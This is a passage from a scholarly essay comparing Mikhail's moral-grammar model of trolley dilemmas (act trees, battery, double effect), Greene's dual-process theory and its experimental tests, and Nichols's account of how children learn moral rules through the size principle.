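The tree forks when the train turns, at which point the five are already safe and the train has not yet reached the man. We then look for forbidden acts and find a battery and a homicide. The man has not consented to either, and under the model's assumptions a reasonable person would not agree to die for strangers, so consent is not a defence. The remaining possible defence is double effect. Its four conditions hold because both forbidden acts are side effects, Denise aims at the rescue, five lives outweigh one, and her only alternative is to let the five die. Turning the train is therefore permissible.

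Throwing the switch is also obligatory if any rule forbids Denise to leave it alone. The rescue principle does not forbid this if saving the five would mean breaking a more basic rule, and she can save them only by committing a battery and a homicide. So she may throw the switch or leave it alone. If the side track were empty, she would have to turn the train. Her freedom to do either depends on counting a homicide as a breach of a more basic rule even when double effect permits it. Otherwise, the rescue principle would require her to kill the man.

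Here is the tree for Footbridge, with Frank as the agent:

- Frank touches the man, t(−m): means, battery
  - Frank pushes the man off the bridge, t(0): means, battery
    - Frank causes the train to hit the man, t(+n): means, battery
      - Frank prevents the train from killing the five, t(+n+o): end
      - Frank kills the man, t(+n+p): side effect, homicide

(The first step strains Goldman's test a little. Frank does not push the man merely by touching him, so the touch is really a preparation for the push.)

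Frank commits three batteries, all before the rescue and as a means to it. Condition (a) of double effect therefore fails, so the prohibition of battery stands and the push is forbidden. The rescue principle does not change this verdict, since it does not require anyone to save people by breaking a more basic rule.

### Loop and Man-in-Front

The slides don't include a tree for Loop, but the same steps produce one. Ned turns the train onto a side track that rejoins the main track, and the five escape only because a heavy man on the side track slows the train.

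- Ned throws the switch, t(0): means
  - Ned turns the train, t(+n): means
    - Ned causes the train to hit the man, t(+n+o): means, battery
      - Ned prevents the train from killing the five, t(+n+o+p): end
      - Ned kills the man, t(+n+o+q): side effect, homicide

Ned's tree is identical to Denise's up to the turning of the train. But turning the train is not enough to save the five, because the track loops back to them. The fork therefore comes after the collision, one step later than in Switch, which puts the battery on the branch that leads to the end. Condition (a) fails, so the model classifies the act as forbidden, although Ned never touches anyone. Whether people condemn Ned this firmly is an empirical question.

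In Man-in-Front, a heavy object slows the train and the man is standing in front of it:

- Oscar throws the switch: means
  - Oscar turns the train: means
    - Oscar causes the train to hit the man: side effect, battery
      - Oscar kills the man: side effect, homicide
    - Oscar causes the train to hit the object: means
      - Oscar prevents the train from killing the five: end

In this tree, Oscar's battery is a side effect even though the train hits the man before it reaches the object. A battery is a means if the path back from the rescue to the agent's movement passes through it, and here the path goes through the object instead. A reader who compared only Switch, where the good effect comes before the harm, and Footbridge, where the harm comes first, could wrongly conclude that a harm is a means whenever it comes first.

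With all four trees in place, the conditions for double effect come out as follows:

| Condition | Switch | Footbridge | Loop | Man-in-Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No forbidden act is an end or a means | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| (b) The agent aims at the rescue and not at the death | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| (c) The good outweighs the bad | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
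| (d) There is no better alternative | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permissible |

The method also applies outside trolley problems. In a story that Cushman and colleagues used to study physical contact, an injured aquarium visitor is lying on the pipe that supplies oxygen to five people in an underwater pod, and he will die if anyone moves him. In one version Connor pushes him off the pipe, and in the other Mike pulls the pipe out from under him. On Mikhail's analysis, both men commit battery, but Connor's is a means because he has to move the man's body to free the pipe, while Mike's is a side effect because he needs to move only the pipe. If this is right, some of people's apparent aversion to physical contact may be an aversion to using someone as a means.

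### Is the death a means?

Defenders of double effect have long faced the objection that Frank does not need the man to die, only a heavy body in front of the train. If the man somehow stopped the train and walked away, Frank's plan would still have worked. The death therefore seems to be a foreseen side effect, like the death in Switch, which would mean that double effect should permit the push.

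Mikhail's tree for Footbridge is consistent with the first part of this objection. The slides place the homicide at t(+n+p) and the rescue at t(+n+o), both measured from the collision. The death and the rescue are separate results of the train hitting the man, so the death is not a step toward the rescue. This is why condition (b) holds even for Frank in the table.

The conclusion does not follow, though, because the push and the collision are both means to the rescue. Frank cannot carry out his plan without making contact with the man, and that contact is a battery. The model classifies the act as forbidden because Frank intends the contact, whatever he hopes will happen to the man afterwards.

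If we delete the prohibition of battery and run Footbridge again, the model permits Frank to push the man. The only forbidden act left is the homicide, which is a side effect, so all four conditions hold. A machine with a correct act tree but only a rule against intended killing would therefore reach the wrong verdict in Footbridge.

Mikhail's definition also supplies the rule that Foot could not state for her cave explorers, who can escape only by blasting a fat man out of the entrance. Blowing someone to pieces is a harmful contact in its own right, so nobody has to decide whether the death is separate from the explosion. Mikhail does not claim that this settles whether the explorers may do it. In one version of Foot's story, the man's head is inside the cave and he will drown with the others, so Mikhail suggests that he might be presumed to consent. The explorers could perhaps also plead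 self-preservation.

A critic could press the objection further and say that Frank does not intend a *harmful* contact either, only that something heavy be in the way. But under the definition, the goal may be either harmful or merely offensive contact, meaning contact that would offend a reasonable person's sense of dignity. Grabbing a stranger and shoving him off a bridge would do that even if he landed on a mattress. This reply is weaker for Loop, where Ned never grabs anybody and the only contact he needs is between the train and the man. If the formula requires Ned to have harm or offence as his goal, he can deny that he did. It can condemn him only if it requires merely that he aims at the contact and knows it to be harmful.

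The looser reading has support in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Warren Quinn reworked double effect around "direct agency", which "requires neither that harm itself be useful" nor that the useful thing have an especially close causal connection to the harm. For Quinn, the important point is that the agent deliberately involves the victim to gain something from that involvement, as Ned does and Denise does not. Quinn's version gives up the simple rule that people may never intend harm, as does Mikhail's model on the looser reading.

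### What the model leaves out

The derivations above treat every outcome as certain. Denise knows that the train will hit the man, and Frank knows that the man's body will stop the train. In his account of battery, Mikhail deliberately sets aside how probable a contact must be for an agent to count as knowing about it, and whether the agent's own estimate or a reasonable person's matters. Chapter 6 of the book handles risk with a calculus borrowed from the jurist Henry Terry. It weighs the size of a risk and the value of what it endangers against the value of the agent's goal, the chance that taking the risk will achieve that goal, and the chance that the goal could not be achieved otherwise. The trolley cases do not test this part of the model because all their probabilities are one.

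The model has no degrees of wrongness either. It can forbid an act but cannot rank one forbidden act as worse than another, whereas Cushman and colleagues asked people to judge each act on a seven-point scale. This also affects which acts it forbids. Suppose someone can reach the emergency brake and save five people only by shoving a bystander out of the way, which will bruise him. The shove is a purposeful battery and a means, so condition (a) fails and the model forbids it. Hardly anyone would agree. The shove could be permitted by adding the law's defence of necessity, or by assuming that the bystander would consent to a bruise, but we would then have to explain why necessity excuses a bruise and not a death, which requires the degrees the model lacks.

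The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a harder case of this kind. After a car accident on a lonely road, a driver could get help for badly injured passengers by twisting a child's arm until her grandmother hands over her car keys. Nagel thinks the driver may not do this, and the model gives the same verdict. Presumably many people who accept the shove would hesitate to twist the arm, but a rule that checks only whether the means include a battery treats the two cases alike.

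The number of people harmed matters only in condition (c). With five lives against one, a simple count is enough. The model does not specify whether two against one is also enough, or how to weigh a death against several serious injuries. Because condition (a) is applied before any weighing, the verdict on Frank would be the same even if the train were carrying a bomb that would kill a million people. Some people would change their minds in that case, and a model of their moral grammar would need either a threshold or a further rule.

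The biggest omission is at the start, where the conversion rules do not explain how a mind or a program would get from a story's sentences to its events, which is the job of a moral parser. Mikhail states the rules in English, for readers who already understand the stories. "Identify the events and put them in order" is a sufficient instruction for someone who knows that trains kill the people they hit and that, in these stories, a large man can stop one.

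They also do not always determine which description is correct. Someone could describe Ned as first saving the five from a train approaching from one side, and then saving them from the danger he created by sending it round the loop. On that description, turning the train achieves something good before the train reaches the man, so it is less clear that the collision is just a means to the end.

A case by the philosophers Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen shows how much can depend on a choice at the causal stage. A gunman is about to shoot Angela, who is at the end of a cinema queue. She leaps aside, and the bullet kills Brenda, who is next in line. In a second version, Angela pulls Brenda in front of her as a shield. When Boorse and Sorensen gave their students this pair and a similar one about running away from a bear, 84% said that sacrificing the other person was immoral but ducking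 was not.

Mikhail explains the difference by noting that only the shield involves a purposeful battery. That explains the verdict on the shield but does not fully explain the verdict on ducking. If leaping aside causes the bullet to hit Brenda, Angela has knowingly committed a battery and a homicide, and double effect cannot excuse her because one life does not outweigh another. The model gives the students' answer only if the gunman, not Angela, causes Brenda's death. Most people would say that he does, but the conversion rules do not explain why.

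## The case for two processes

Emotion plays no part in Mikhail's model. Greene's dual-process theory starts from the fact that most people find it much more horrible to imagine shoving a man off a bridge than throwing a switch. Greene thinks this difference is why they condemn Frank and excuse Denise.

On Greene's theory, the automatic system reacts emotionally to harm that the agent inflicts up close, while the controlled system separately compares outcomes. In Switch there is little emotional reaction, and five deaths are worse than one, so most people approve. In Footbridge the comparison favours pushing by the same margin, but the emotional reaction against pushing usually outweighs this, so most people disapprove. He calls approval of the sacrifice "characteristically utilitarian", after the ethical theory that judges acts by their outcomes, and disapproval "characteristically deontological",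 after theories based on duties. People can give either verdict without knowing these theories.

### Automatic settings and manual mode

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares the moral brain to a camera that has automatic settings, such as "portrait" and "landscape", and a manual mode. The automatic settings are efficient but inflexible. They work well in the situations the manufacturer had in mind, but in others the photographer has to adjust the camera by hand. Gut reactions are like the automatic settings, and conscious reasoning is like the manual mode. Greene thinks good moral judgment needs both.

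Another argument for automatic reactions is evolutionary. Kürthy (2019) sets it out in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, a thesis that defends the linguistic analogy. People do better if they cooperate, but each can often do better still by cheating. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament for computer programs that repeatedly played a game with this structure. The winner, Tit-for-Tat, was the shortest program entered. It cooperated at first and then copied the other player's last move. Greene thinks emotions such as gratitude, anger and shame play a similar role in people, leading them to return favours and resist cheats without working out why they should.

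A reaction against violence could be useful in the same way. Someone who shoves a stranger off a bridge is hardly ever saving five lives, so a mind that always reacts against shoving will seldom go wrong. It will also react that way to Footbridge, an invented case where shoving the stranger does save five. This would explain why people feel sure of their verdict on Footbridge but have trouble justifying it, and why a minority disagree.

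The theory could also undermine the argument for moral grammar. Kürthy points out that if people condemned anything done by an agent with three legs, they could use this simple cue to judge any number of new acts without a grammar.

### The 2001 experiment

Greene and four co-authors (2001) tested the theory's central idea in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. Eighteen undergraduates, in two groups of nine, each judged 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. They had up to 46 seconds to read each one and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The materials included 25 "personal" moral dilemmas, 19 "impersonal" ones, and non-moral questions such as whether to travel by bus or by train.

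Two coders classified a dilemma as personal if it met three criteria:

- The act could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm.
- The harm would fall on a particular person or on members of a particular group.
- The harm would not result from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else.

The third criterion reflected the idea that a person who diverts a threat only "edits" the harm, while Frank "authors" it. The personal dilemmas included Footbridge, taking one person's organs to save five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal ones included Switch, keeping the money in a lost wallet, and voting for a policy that would probably cause more deaths than the alternatives.

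In both groups, the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus were more active during personal dilemmas than during other dilemmas. Earlier studies had associated these areas with emotion. Some areas associated with working memory were less active, although one of these differences did not appear in the second group.

The researchers also measured reaction times in the second group. They expected people who approved of pushing the man to answer slowly, because they would have to go against their own reaction. In the similar Stroop effect, people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, because they cannot help reading the word. In the personal dilemmas, "appropriate" answers were slower than "inappropriate" ones, while in the other dilemmas there was no significant difference. To test whether unpopular answers simply take longer,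 the researchers had added cases in which approval was the popular answer. In one, a parent can smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing the baby, the parent and several other people. Most participants approved, but slowly. The researchers concluded that emotion influences moral judgment and does not merely accompany it.

The reaction times turned out to be weak evidence. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed them dilemma by dilemma. In their critical review of the dual-process theory, *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) report that the predicted pattern depended on a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants approved of the act. Kürthy mentions a dilemma that hardly anyone would find difficult, in which a young architect considers pushing his despicable boss off a building just to be rid of him. People presumably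 reject such acts at once, which lowers the average response time for "inappropriate". When McGuire and colleagues removed the dilemmas with almost no approval, the pattern disappeared.

In his reply, Greene (2009) conceded that his critics had "convincingly overturned" his interpretation of the reaction times, but he maintained that other studies still supported the theory. He also argued that his critics had treated two independent ideas as one: the division between two processes and the division between personal and impersonal dilemmas. The original paper had already described the personal category as only a "first cut".

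The brain scans have a different weakness. Researchers can infer an emotion from activity in a brain area only if that area does little else, and Quinlan and Cohen argue that the areas in question have many other functions. Several of them belong to a network that is active when people rest or let their minds wander. In a 2018 study, its activity reflected how much detail people held in mind rather than the emotional tone of their experience.

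### Load and time pressure

Brain scans show only that brain activity and moral verdicts are correlated. *Scientific American*'s *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains that researchers can test for causes by interfering with the mental process. If controlled reasoning produces approval of harmful acts, then people who are busy with another task should approve of them less often or more slowly.

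In 2008, Greene and colleagues had 82 participants judge dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. The digit task slowed approvals by 0.75 seconds on average and had no effect on the speed of disapprovals, as the theory predicts. It did not change how many people approved. Kürthy adds that approvals and disapprovals were equally fast without the digits, though overriding an emotional reaction should take time. He also suggests that the digit task may have interfered with settling a conflict between two answers rather than with counting lives.

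Several later experiments supported the theory more directly. In small studies of 67 and 80 people, Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that those who had to answer quickly disapproved more often in the personal dilemmas that pit harm against a greater good. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) found that a memory task reduced approval of killing one person to save five, but not of killing one to save 500.

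The largest test went against the theory. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. About half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group approved of 48.6% of the harmful acts and the delayed group 45.3%, not a significant difference. In Footbridge, 25% of the hurried group approved, compared with 15% of the delayed group. In a second experiment with 311 Swedish students, those under cognitive load approved of 46.0% of the acts and the others 50.7%, also not a significant difference. If 35 seconds is plenty of time to deliberate, as a defender of the theory could say, that might explain a null result, but not why hurried people were more willing to push the man.

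Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people for an immediate answer and then for a considered one. In about 74% of cases people approved both times, and in about 11% they switched from disapproval to approval. So in most cases where people ended up approving, they had not needed to correct a first reaction.

Greene has since accepted that neither verdict is reliably faster. He still holds that they come from different processes, with disapproval of the push coming from a feeling about the act itself and approval from an explicit comparison of costs and benefits. That comparison can be quick when the choice is between one death and five. This version fits the timing results better, but it no longer includes the prediction that was easiest to test.

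### The myopic module

The theory still has to explain what triggers the automatic reaction. Greene's standard example of an automatic setting is the amygdala, a brain region that responds to wide-open eyes even when people see them too briefly to notice. The cue is the extra white around the iris. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) names two factors that together strongly affect moral verdicts, whether the agent uses personal force, meaning the force of their own muscles, and whether the harm is a means. It is easy to see how a push could trigger a gut reaction, but harder to see why the reaction would depend on whether a harm is a means or a side effect.

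In his book *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene answers with what the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) calls the modular myopia hypothesis. Kürthy explains that when people think about an act, they form a mental plan much like Mikhail's act tree, with a main chain of steps to the goal and side branches for other effects. A module, or specialised mental mechanism, processes the main chain from the first movement to the goal and triggers an emotional reaction if the chain includes a harm. Greene calls the module myopic because it never processes the side branches.

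In Frank's case, the main chain runs from the push to the collision to the rescue, so the module detects a harm. In Denise's, it runs from the switch to the turning of the train to the rescue. The death of the man on the side track is on a branch, so it triggers no strong reaction. Denise's critics and defenders know that he will die, but only through conscious reasoning, in which they also consider the five people she saves.

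Greene gives two reasons why an automatic process would have this blind spot. First, to check a side branch, the module would have to store the point where it left the main chain and return to it, and a quick process that uses little computation lacks the memory for that. Second, the steps to a goal are few and easy to represent, while the number of side effects has no limit. Turning a train, for example, might also delay its passengers, wear out the switch and frighten a dog.

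Searching the main chain for harm is nearly the same as checking condition (a) of Mikhail's principle of double effect, which concerns whether a forbidden act is the agent's end or a means to it. The module reacts in Footbridge and Loop but not in Switch or Man-in-Front, and Mikhail's model divides the four trolley cases the same way.

Kürthy concludes that Greene has in effect given up simple cues. A shove, a poisoned drink and a pulled-away chair have no visible feature in common, as wide eyes do, and participants in these experiments only read about the acts anyway. Before the module can find a harm in the plan, something else must first work out the plan's causes, goals and effects, and that is a structural description. Kürthy is right that this supports the argument for moral grammar, but only the part about structured representation. Kürthy also notes that a more modest theory, with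 two separate systems and no reliance on simple cues, as in the work of Cushman and colleagues, is easy to combine with the linguistic analogy.

Greene and Mikhail still disagree on two points. Greene's module produces a feeling of varying strength that other considerations can outweigh, while Mikhail's model produces a prohibition that only a recognised exception can lift. They also interpret the distinction between means and side effects differently. In Mikhail's model, it is part of the content of people's moral rules. Greene thinks it may only reflect cognitive limits, in which case people excuse Denise partly because the module does not detect the man she kills.

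The module also has some problems. Bammel argues in *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind* that the dual-process theory depends on the mind being divided into modules, so the theory is in doubt if the mind is not modular. And if the module worked alone, people should react to Loop as they do to Footbridge, but the 2001 paper reported that most people accept turning the train in Loop. Greene therefore needs personal force as a second factor, and he admits that the two factors together do not explain every result.

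### Does emotion cause the verdict or follow it?

Mikhail has a different explanation for the 2001 results. He classified Greene's 25 personal dilemmas by legal category and found that 22 were batteries or homicides, usually both. Two more involved sexual assault, and the last was a failure to rescue. Only five of the 19 impersonal dilemmas were batteries, and only one of those was purposeful. The other 14 included fraud, tax evasion, insider trading and theft, as well as five cases about weighing risks in vaccination or environmental policy.

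The brain-imaging study compared people's responses to violent crimes with their responses to a mix of other problems. People find murder more upsetting than insider trading, but that does not show that they think murder is wrong because it upsets them. On Mikhail's account, the mind first unconsciously classifies an act as battery, rape or murder. This classification leads to the verdict, and the emotion is a response to it.

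His count is less surprising than it looks, because coders who selected for serious bodily harm to particular people and left out diverted threats such as Denise's were bound to collect purposeful batteries. But this supports his point. The criteria were about who would be harmed, how badly, and by what causal route, rather than how upsetting a dilemma was, and a structural description contains those kinds of facts.

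Defenders of the dual-process theory can reply that an act's legal category does not determine people's verdict on it. The architect who kills his boss and the parent who smothers the baby both commit homicide, yet almost everyone condemns the architect and most participants approved of the parent. Something besides the classification must make people's verdicts depend on the outcome. Mikhail might answer that the baby will die either way and so would hypothetically consent, as he suggests for the man stuck in the cave whose head is inside. He would then need to show that people's verdicts vary with whether the victim is doomed.

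A second reply comes from a 2004 study by Greene and colleagues, which Quinlan and Cohen describe. It compared approvals with disapprovals within the personal dilemmas, so a difference between violent and non-violent cases could not explain the result. When people approved of the harm, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with abstract reasoning and self-control, was more active. This design avoids Mikhail's objection, but the conclusion still depends on inferring a mental process from an active brain area.

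The strongest evidence that emotion contributes to the verdict is that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who tend to have blunted emotional responses, approve of acts like Frank's more often than other people do.

Both sides can now accept that classification comes first. The remaining question is whether emotion then helps to produce the verdict or merely follows it. Mikhail allows that this difference may disappear at some levels of description of the brain. But it matters at the level of behaviour, because weakening the emotion would change the verdict only if emotion helps to produce it.

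### Where the predictions differ

The two theories make the same predictions about Switch and Footbridge, so only other cases can distinguish between them. The table compares Mikhail's model with Greene's later theory, in which personal force and harm as a means together produce the strong reaction.

| Change | Mikhail's model | Greene's theory |
|---|---|---|
| The man in Footbridge is still a means, but Frank drops him through a trap door by using a switch | Still forbidden | Many more people approve |
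| The agent pushes someone, but the harm is only a side effect | Permissible if the good outweighs the harm | Little effect, because the harm is not a means |
| Pushing the man would save a million people instead of five | Still forbidden, unless the model gains a new rule | More people approve |
| The person judging has a weakened emotional response | No change | More people approve of pushing |
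| A surgeon amputates a patient's leg to save the patient's life | Permissible, because the patient consents | Most people approve, but may feel some aversion |

Cases in which someone uses personal force and causes harm as a side effect are a poor way to distinguish the two theories, since both predict that people will approve. They were a better test of Greene's original criteria, which would count any such shove as personal.

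The theories also differ about disagreement between people. If everyone shares the same rules and understands the story in the same way, their verdicts should mostly agree. Greene expects people to divide when the feeling and the comparison of outcomes are about equally strong, and some people to lean consistently towards one or the other.

Greene's predictions are harder to refute than Mikhail's. Quinlan and Cohen complain that Greene's theory does not specify when the emotional process will become active or how it competes with reasoning, so a researcher who fails to find a predicted effect can always say that the dilemma did not arouse enough emotion. Mikhail's model makes more definite predictions, although its defenders can dismiss an awkward verdict as a performance error. The two theories conflict most clearly over Loop, where Ned uses the man as a means without touching him. Mikhail's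 model classes turning the train as forbidden, while Greene expects most people to permit it.

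## The case that moral rules are learned

Some philosophers and psychologists agree with Mikhail that quick moral verdicts follow unconscious rules, but they think children learn these rules from experience, much as they learn what words mean. If they are right, adults have a moral grammar, but universal moral grammar is false.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols has developed this view in most detail. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) presented it as an alternative to both emotion-based theories of moral judgment and an innate moral grammar. Nichols extended it to other features of moral rules in *Rational Rules* (2021). He accepts that children acquire subtle rules that nobody spells out for them, but he rejects the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, which claims that children have too little evidence to learn such rules.

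May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains that Nichols thinks children usually learn a rule like respecting their elders because someone tells them, not the way a rat learns to avoid the electrified corner of a cage. But parents seldom say how far a rule extends, and much of what they tell young children about right and wrong is "no!" or "don't!". So a child who knows that breaking toys is wrong still has to work out whether it is also wrong to let a toy get broken.

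Other critics of innateness disagree with Nichols about how moral learning works. Prinz thinks children acquire moral sentiments, largely through adults' anger and punishment, whereas Nichols thinks they unconsciously weigh evidence about rules. In *Moral Nativism*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2010) treats moral judgment as a skill that children learn in surroundings adults organise to help them. In *Is Morality a Gadget?*, Heyes (2019) argues that adults can pass on their morality unintentionally, through their emotional reactions and choice of words. A mother who cannot state the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect may still get angrier about one than the other, and her child can learn from that.

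Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, adds that babies get far more evidence from months of watching people than from the few lessons their parents give them. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do, and by 12 to 16 months they can relate means to goals.

### How three examples can favour a narrow rule

The central idea in Nichols's account is the size principle. When two hypotheses fit the evidence, each new example that fits both counts in favour of the one that covers fewer cases.

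Theresa Lopez, a philosopher who worked on the 2016 article, illustrates this with a word-learning experiment in *Learning Moral Rules* (2018), a post on the blog Dance of Reason. Three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word used for one Dalmatian applied it to dogs in general, while those who heard it used for three Dalmatians applied it only to Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

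The same reasoning can apply to moral rules. Suppose a girl is trying to work out her teacher's rule about toys. The rule might forbid only breaking them, or it might also forbid letting them get broken, for example by leaving them out in the rain. Say there are 10 ways to break a toy and 10 ways to let one get broken. The narrow rule then covers 10 cases, and the wide rule covers 20, including the same 10. The girl sees the teacher tell off three children, each for breaking a toy.

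If the teacher has the narrow rule and every case is equally likely to come up, the probability of each case the girl saw is 1 in 10, and the probability of all three is 1 in 1,000. Under the wide rule, the probabilities are 1 in 20 and 1 in 8,000. So the three examples favour the narrow rule by

(20/10)³ = 8 to 1.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody can count the ways to break a toy. If the girl originally thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 89% sure of the narrow one. A fourth example would raise the odds to 16 to 1. But if the teacher tells off one child for leaving a toy in the rain, the narrow rule is wrong, no matter how many examples supported it.

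The calculation assumes that the girl's examples come evenly from everything the rule forbids. This may be false, because a teacher is more likely to notice a child smashing a toy than a child walking past one in the rain. If the girl would never see anyone told off for neglect under either rule, three examples of breaking leave the odds at 1 to 1. The argument therefore depends on what adults correct and what children assume about those corrections, and neither is easy to measure.

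The 2016 experiments support the basic prediction. According to Judgment Misguided's *Learning social rules* (2016), another blog post, when participants saw only violations in which someone's act caused a certain outcome, they applied the rule to other acts with such outcomes but not to failures to prevent them. They included omissions only if some of the examples were omissions.

### Hibbles and Glerks

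Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more precisely by asking people to infer whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. For most participants, the inhabitants belonged to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which they saw four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and were told of each, "This is against the rule." They had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too.

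The researchers varied the size of the group that the four offenders came from. If it makes up 20% of the islanders, the size principle favours a rule for that group alone by (100/20)⁴, or 625 to 1. If it makes up 80%, the odds are only about 2.4 to 1. The table compares what participants did with the predictions for a learner who starts with no preference between the rules. The researchers tested 120 children aged five to eight in two of the conditions.

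| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Predicted to apply the rule to the other group | Adults who did | Children who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The adults' answers changed in the predicted direction, but the adults extended the rule to the other group much more often than the formula predicts. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out expecting rules to apply to everyone. Learners need some starting assumption like this, because the size principle alone would always favour a rule that covers only the examples they have seen. An account of moral learning therefore also has to explain where the starting assumptions come from.

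The children's results fit the theory less well. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor to the island, in 24% of trials when the offenders came from the minority and 55% when they came from the majority. Five- and six-year-olds did so in 62% and 58% of trials respectively, so the size of the group made almost no difference to their judgments, although it did affect how they described the rule in their own words. Preschool children can clearly reason this way about words, but five-year-olds did not do so when judging who had broken a simple rule about ribbons. This is some evidence against the idea that they learn moral distinctions the same way.

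### Learning what rules are usually like

In the toy example, one scolding favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Yet participants in the 2016 experiments concluded that the rule covered only acts from a single violation in which someone deliberately caused an outcome, so they must have been inclined to think so beforehand.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people could learn this bias rather than be born with it. It would then be what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, a generalisation about generalisations. If you have opened several bags of marbles and each contained only one colour, you will expect a new bag to be all blue once you draw a blue marble from it. Similarly, if most of the rules a person has learned forbid doing things, they will expect a new rule to do the same.

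Ayars and Nichols first taught people either three rules against causing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. Those who had learned rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think a new rule also forbade allowing one. In another study, three such rules had a larger effect than one. In the last study, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to interpret a new rule as covering accidents.

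These experiments show that a few examples can shift the bias, but not that experience created it. A person could be born with a weak preference for act-based rules that later evidence changes. Hauser's parameters with default settings would behave in much the same way. To find out whether the bias is innate or learned, researchers would need to know what children expect before they have learned many rules.

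Nichols offers a similar explanation of Mikhail's principle of natural liberty, which permits whatever no rule forbids. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus say that a learner can fill the gaps in a rule system either with this principle or with its opposite, which forbids whatever no rule permits. People's choice seems to depend on how they learned the rules. In one experiment, participants who learned that mice may enter the red barn and the yellow barn concluded that mice may not enter the green one. The learner can assume that everything else is forbidden if the teacher lists permissions, and that everything else is probably allowed if the teacher lists prohibitions, as parents mostly do.

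### What a rational learner can get wrong

Nichols calls this kind of learning rational because people's confidence matches their evidence, but rational learning does not guarantee good rules. In a society where only men may vote, a rational child will learn that only men may vote. The blog Judgment Misguided objects that the method suits arbitrary rules better than moral ones. Once people ask what a rule is for, they may find that a wider rule would serve its purpose better, and according to the blog, probably few rules about acts would survive that question.

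May makes a related point about adults. Many Americans came to accept gay people after a friend or relative came out, because they could not reconcile respecting that person's relationship with condemning others like it. They changed their view to resolve this inconsistency rather than by inferring a rule from examples. Adults also learn from the results of their choices. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 people 13 realistic dilemmas in which following a moral rule meant making one choice and cost-benefit reasoning favored the other. After each choice, participants saw what happened, and they came to rely more on whichever approach had produced better consequences.

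Some learning theorists think that children learn something broader than rules. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) built a formal model of how a child could infer from adults' sparse and inconsistent judgments how much to value different people. Such a theory could explain why someone favours relatives over strangers, which the trolley rules do not cover.

### Can the size principle teach double effect?

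May reports that Nichols extends the size principle to the distinction between means and side effects. A child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off a fire alarm knowing that the noise will make the classmate cry. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms. If adults object only when a child upsets someone on purpose, a learner should conclude that the rule covers only intended harms.

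However, adults often object to side effects. May lists unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays among the ordinary wrongs that nobody commits on purpose. A single reprimand for a foreseen harm would refute the narrow rule, as a reprimand about the rain did in the toy example. May thinks Nichols can accept that some rules are wide, but the principle of double effect is more complicated than either the narrow rule or the wide one. It permits some foreseen harms and forbids others, as people do when they condemn Foot's merchants for selling poisonous oil but excuse Denise.

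The size principle can select this rule only if the learner is already considering it. Nativists, who think some moral principles are innate, can reply that Nichols has assumed what he needed to explain, because his learners start with concepts such as agent, cause, intention and wrong, and a short list of candidate rules. Real moral rules also have exceptions for self-defence, honest mistakes and threats, which are much harder to learn than a rule about ribbons.

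This reply is a strong objection to the claim that the size principle explains all of moral grammar, but it does not show that the missing part is innate and specific to morality. Hauser and colleagues accept that people use general abilities to work out who caused what and why, and Railton's evidence about babies suggests that these abilities develop early. This leaves open why children would consider a rule that depends on the difference between means and side effects.

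### Cause and intention

Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, propose that the distinctions between acts and omissions and between means and side effects come from the way people think about actions in general, so children don't have to learn them as part of a moral rule. They found that people see someone who acts as more of a cause of the outcome than someone who lets it happen, and see a harm as more intentional if it is a means than if it is a side effect. In their analysis, the first distinction affected moral verdicts mainly through judgments of cause, and the second through judgments of intention.

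If this is right, a child who learned little more than that it is wrong to cause harm intentionally could still give roughly the verdicts Mikhail's model predicts. People would condemn Frank more than Denise because they think he intends to harm the man. They would condemn James, who poisons someone, more than Robert, who withholds an antidote, because they think James does more to cause the death. This would also explain why so few people can state the means principle, since their moral rules would not include it.

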